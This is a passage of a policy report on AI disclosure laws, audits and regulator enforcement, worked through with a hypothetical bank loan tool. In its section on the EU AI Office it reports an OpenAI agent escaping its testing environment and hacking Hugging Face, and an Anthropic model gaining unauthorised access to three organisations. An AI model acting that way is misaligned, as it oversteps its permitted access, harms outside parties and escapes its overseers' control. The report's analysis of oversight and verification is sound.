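| Human oversight | Assessment to regulators, measures to deployers and usually the public | No specific duty | No duty to report how well overseers perform |
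| Incidents | Serious incidents to regulators | Serious incidents to the AI Office, for models with systemic risk | Critical safety incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York |

The EU's rules for high-risk systems come closest to covering the nine things that developers should disclose, and they are the only rules in the table that deal directly with a loan tool's error rate. The state laws give the public more information about extreme risks but almost nothing about ordinary reliability. For example, SB 53 would not require a developer to disclose that its frontier model misreads one payslip in ten.

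The public learns least about incidents. Under the EU's rules, incident reports go to authorities, and the database entry has no field for them. California will publish annual reports on critical safety incidents from 2027, but the information will be anonymised and combined. A bank choosing a loan tool could not learn from either source how often each product had failed elsewhere.

Developers can also keep failures during training private, because the documentation rules mainly cover models and systems that companies release. Google probably had no duty to report the training run in which it accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning, since the run was not part of any production model. Other developers could make the same mistake without disclosing it.

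None of these laws expressly requires evidence that overseers catch errors. The loan tool's developer could describe a review step in the manual and assess it in the technical file without watching a reviewer use the tool. This is a serious omission in the AI Act, which relies on oversight to reduce the risks that remain after design and testing.

A regulator could still make a good case for demanding such evidence. The technical file must demonstrate that the system meets all the requirements for high-risk systems, including that people can oversee it "effectively". Annex IV also requires the developer to document the metrics it used to measure compliance. A catch rate and a false override rate are obvious metrics for oversight, and it is hard to see how a developer could demonstrate effectiveness without something like them.

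The Commission could support this reading without new legislation, because the amended Act requires it to issue guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of deployers. It could use those guidelines to explain that assessing human oversight means testing it with people, and to recommend that developers include the results in the manual. The bank would then see the two rates before buying the tool, and anyone else could find them in the public database.

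## Checking whether disclosures are true and useful

A bank may find an error rate and a catch rate for the loan tool in the EU database, but it still has to decide whether to believe them. The developer designed the tests, ran them and wrote up the results, and it earns more if the tool looks good. Even true figures are useful only if someone at the bank acts on them.

### Five ways a disclosure can fail

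A developer can fill in everything the law requires and still leave the bank no wiser.

| Failure | Example from the loan tool | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| False | The developer reports 3% errors, but the tool is wrong in 5% of similar cases | A fresh test finds more errors than chance can explain |
| Selective | The developer reports 97% accuracy overall and leaves out the 60% for seasonal workers | The technical file contains results that are missing from the manual |
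| Too vague to test | "Highly accurate, with human review" | No possible test result would contradict it |
| Out of date | The figures are for version 3.2, but the bank runs version 3.4 | The version numbers do not match |
| Unread | The manual includes a warning about short payslips, but the bank treats them like any others | Nobody at the bank can name a decision that the warning changed |

Selective disclosure is hard to spot because every published figure may be true. Suppose the tool's true accuracy is 96%, and the developer tests it on ten separate sets of 500 applications. There is roughly an 80% chance that the tool scores 97% or better on at least one set. If the developer publishes only that result, the bank can't tell that there were nine others. A regulator could find out by asking for every test the developer ran.

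### Disclosure without a critical audience

Kemper and Kolkman (2019) argue in *Transparent to whom?* that an algorithm can be held to account only if it has a critical audience, people able and willing to challenge it. One of their examples is the 2050 Calculator, a British government model of energy use and emissions. Its developers let anyone inspect it, but very few people looked at the documentation. The developers also felt that the model's openness led people to contest its results less.

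That was the developers' impression of one model, not a measurement. Still, a bank could easily make the same mistake with the loan tool by treating a long public disclosure as a sign of honesty and skipping its own tests.

Even insiders may not understand a whole system. Kemper and Kolkman report that a developer of Pensim2, a British pension model, said they had no idea how some of its parameters had been developed. The researchers add that developers may replace a model before outsiders have finished examining it.

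In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford question whether looking inside a system is the right goal. What a system does depends on its users as well as its code, so someone can see all the code and still not know its effects. An organisation can also hide an important fact by releasing too much material for anyone to read. In *Beyond Transparency: Democratizing Algorithmic Governance*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk notes their further point that transparency may achieve little if citizens cannot punish the officials it exposes.

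Pamuk's own objection is that transparency can leave citizens dependent on experts. Most people, including many officials, can't interpret a model's parameters, so they rely on specialists, who often work for the companies that build such systems. These unelected specialists decide what to explain and what to leave out.

Pamuk gives the example of the child welfare algorithm in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county published much of its data and commissioned outside evaluations, but researchers still disagreed about the results. The designers reported that the tool had reduced racial bias, and a commissioned evaluation found no significant racial bias. Other researchers found racial disparities in the predictions, which staff had reduced by distrusting the tool, and another critic argued that it discriminated against poor families. She argues that county officials should have justified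 their goals and trade-offs in a public forum that reached the families most affected.

She calls this a system-level justification. Officials explain what the system is meant to achieve, how well it does so, and who gains and loses. The public then judges that explanation through hearings, elections or protest. In the Ofqual case, the British government explained how its aims had led to heavy downgrading at large state schools. Protests followed, and the head of Ofqual and the education department's most senior civil servant resigned.

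Pamuk's proposal resembles design publicity, but she puts more weight on forums that can impose consequences. Her objection to transparency applies mainly to technical explanations. People can understand without a specialist's help that a tool is wrong for 40% of seasonal workers, but most would need a specialist to check that figure.

### Trust and trustworthiness

In *A Question of Trust* (2002), the philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguishes trust from trustworthiness. Trust is valuable only when people place it in those who deserve it. By this standard, a polished disclosure does harm if it makes customers trust an unreliable loan tool.

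Pamuk cites O'Neill's observation that distrust of public administration grew in the years when it pursued transparency most forcefully. This counts against the assumption that openness automatically creates trust, though it doesn't show that transparency caused the distrust. O'Neill was more concerned with reducing deception and giving people ways to check what others tell them.

The best reply to all four objections is that the public doesn't have to check the disclosures itself. An inspector who reads a restaurant's hygiene records and can close the kitchen protects everyone who eats there, even if few diners read the records. The critical audience for a loan tool can also be small, provided it has the skill, access and power to act.

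Relying on inspectors still means depending on experts. This is less dangerous if the inspectors publish their methods, so that a rival expert can repeat the work. Pamuk accepts that experts can find errors and bias, and asks for other institutions to keep the experts in check.

### How much AI companies disclose

An inspector can test only what a developer states or hands over. The most systematic measure of what companies publish covers general-purpose models, not products like the loan tool. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model, 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use and effects. The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices and compiled the information themselves for six of the 13.

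The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. A middle group of Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36.

The average had risen from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 before this drop, but the three figures are not strictly comparable. In 2024, the researchers asked companies for reports for the first time, which led the companies to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. For 2025, they rewrote the indicators, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that they made several harder to satisfy. They also scored four companies for the first time, including the two with the lowest scores.

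Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14. Stricter indicators might explain part of these drops, but the addition of new companies can't. Some drops clearly reflect less disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

Companies often published test results, but Wan and colleagues found that many gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test data. If the loan tool's payslip-reading model was trained on the test payslips, a high score might reflect memorization more than skill at reading new payslips.

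EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models, argued in 2023 that the index's first edition rewarded things other than transparency. Adding up the indicators also lets a company make up for hiding its test methods by publishing an organisation chart. And the index measures disclosure, so IBM's score of 95 is not evidence that its models are reliable.

### The developer's own assessment

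The loan tool's developer will carry out its own conformity assessment, the check that the AI Act requires before sale. Article 43 calls this procedure "internal control" (SpringLex, 2024).

This assessment can show that a company has worked through the requirements and signed the result. That has some value because a regulator can later hold the company to what it signed. But a developer that made a mistake in its tests will probably repeat it when checking them, and a dishonest developer will approve its own work.

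### Re-testing the loan tool's error rate

Suppose an auditor wants to check the developer's claim that version 3.2 of the loan tool is wrong in no more than 3% of cases. The auditor draws 1,000 applications at random from those a bank received after the developer finished training and testing that version. The tool can't have learned from these applications, and the developer can't have picked easy ones.

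The auditor's staff work out the right decision for each application from the documents and the bank's rules, without seeing the tool's output, which might sway them. Then the auditor runs version 3.2 on the same applications and counts its errors.

If the true error rate is 3%, the auditor should find about 30 errors, with a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × 0.03 × 0.97) = 5.4

By chance alone, the count would reach 40 or more only about 4% of the time. The auditor can therefore announce in advance that 40 errors will refute the claim. How often the audit reaches that number depends on how bad the tool really is:

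| True error rate | Chance of finding 40 or more errors |
|---|---|
| 3% | 4% |
| 4% | 52% |
| 5% | 94% |

An audit of this size will usually catch a developer that reports a 3% error rate when the true rate is 5%, but it will miss a true rate of 4% about half the time. To have a 90% chance of catching the smaller discrepancy, the auditor would need to check about 2,900 applications and reject the claim if there were 103 or more errors.

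A passing result doesn't prove the claim either. If the auditor finds 35 errors in 1,000, the true error rate could plausibly be from 2.4% to 4.6%.

Nor would 40 errors prove that the developer lied. In the developer's test, seasonal workers made up 5% of applicants, and the tool was wrong for 40% of them and about 1.1% of everyone else. At a bank where they make up 10% of applicants, the same two rates give

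0.10 × 40% + 0.90 × 1.1% = 5.0%

The overall figure would fail the audit at this bank even though both group figures are true, so the auditor should test each group separately. This takes larger samples than a random draw provides. If 5% of applicants are seasonal workers, a random 1,000 would include only about 50 of them, and the auditor could reject the 60% accuracy figure only if the tool got at least 27 wrong. With 500 seasonal workers, 219 errors would be enough, so the auditor could detect a fall in accuracy to 56%. With 50, accuracy would have to fall to 46%.

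The measured rate may also be too low, because the count leaves out any forged payslip that both the tool and the auditor's staff miss.

### Audits of companies and outside evaluators

From 2028, Illinois will require audits that examine a company's conduct more than its product. Each year, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance with the state's law and assess its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the law also sets rules for the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest, and for publishing the report. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reported compliance towards outside verification.

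Such an audit can show whether a company ran the tests promised in its safety framework. It may not show whether those tests were any good, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily. The company also hires the auditor, which gives the auditor an incentive to be lenient that conflict-of-interest rules can only partly remove.

The penalties are modest too. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For the smallest companies the audit rule covers, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of their $500 million annual revenue. Bad publicity from a critical audit report may be a stronger incentive.

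An independent reviewer may still share the developer's assumptions. The United States Congressional Budget Office reviewed Pensim2 and was well qualified to do so because it used the same type of model. Kemper and Kolkman think such a reviewer is unlikely to question whether that type of model is suitable at all, because it relies on one itself. A bank could reduce this problem by having both a machine-learning specialist and a payroll expert check the loan tool.

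Outside evaluators can also test a model themselves, but how much they can establish depends on their access. They can measure a finished model's errors by submitting questions to it, but they need the training records to discover something like Google's accidental penalty on a model's written reasoning. Wan and colleagues found that only some companies let outsiders evaluate their models before release.

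### What the EU AI Office has done

A regulator can investigate a developer without being invited. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, obtain access to the models for testing and order corrective measures. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

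The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, how they monitor use after release and how much access they give outside evaluators. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that many of these companies had published only a sketchy summary of their training data or none at all. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one and then be fined.

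Two incidents soon tested these powers. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office sent both companies requests after judging the documents they had voluntarily disclosed insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising Euronews' reporting. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. If it doesn't, the Office may be unable to use its powers on some of the failures that developers have most reason to keep quiet about.

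Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents had happened and how they had changed their safety practices. So far the Office appears to have asked questions but imposed no fines. The signatories of an open letter that Uuk summarises complain that the most demanding duties still depend on companies' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

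That capacity is limited. Before the enforcement powers took effect, 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

These requests concerned companies that make general-purpose models, so they don't directly help with the loan tool. But if the tool's developer bought a language model and the supplier withheld information that the AI Act requires, the developer can complain through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

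### Employees and incident reports

Some failures are visible only to people inside the company. An engineer at the loan tool's developer may know that the company ran ten tests and published only the best one, which no re-test could reveal. Illinois requires large frontier developers to maintain an anonymous reporting process, give the employee who made the report monthly updates, and send directors quarterly summaries. California also protects whistleblowers at these companies, but New York's law has no such provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

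The Illinois rules would not help the loan tool's engineer, because the company doesn't build frontier models. The AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act, but the high-risk duties that the engineer's company might breach don't apply until December 2027. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened its own whistleblower tool. A regulator can use an allegation as a lead but still needs the records to confirm it.

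Another way to check a developer's earlier claims about a product is to compare them with the product's reported incidents. This is more informative than an overall count of AI incidents. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) counts a record 362 reported incidents in 2025, but that is weak evidence that AI became less reliable, since more people were using it and more may have been reporting problems.

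In the loan tool's published test, 144 of 10,000 decisions were wrongful refusals. A bank with similar applicants might handle 10,000 applications a day. If it regularly upheld 200 complaints about each day's refusals, the developer's figure would be too low for that bank. If it upheld only 20, the figure could still be too low, because many refused applicants never complain.

A specific promise is easier to refute than a vague one. After the February incident, the developer stated that the tool now passes unfamiliar payslip layouts to a person. A single refusal in which the tool misread a new layout without passing it to a person would disprove that. The bank should keep a dated copy of every disclosure it relies on, so that the developer can't quietly change the promise.
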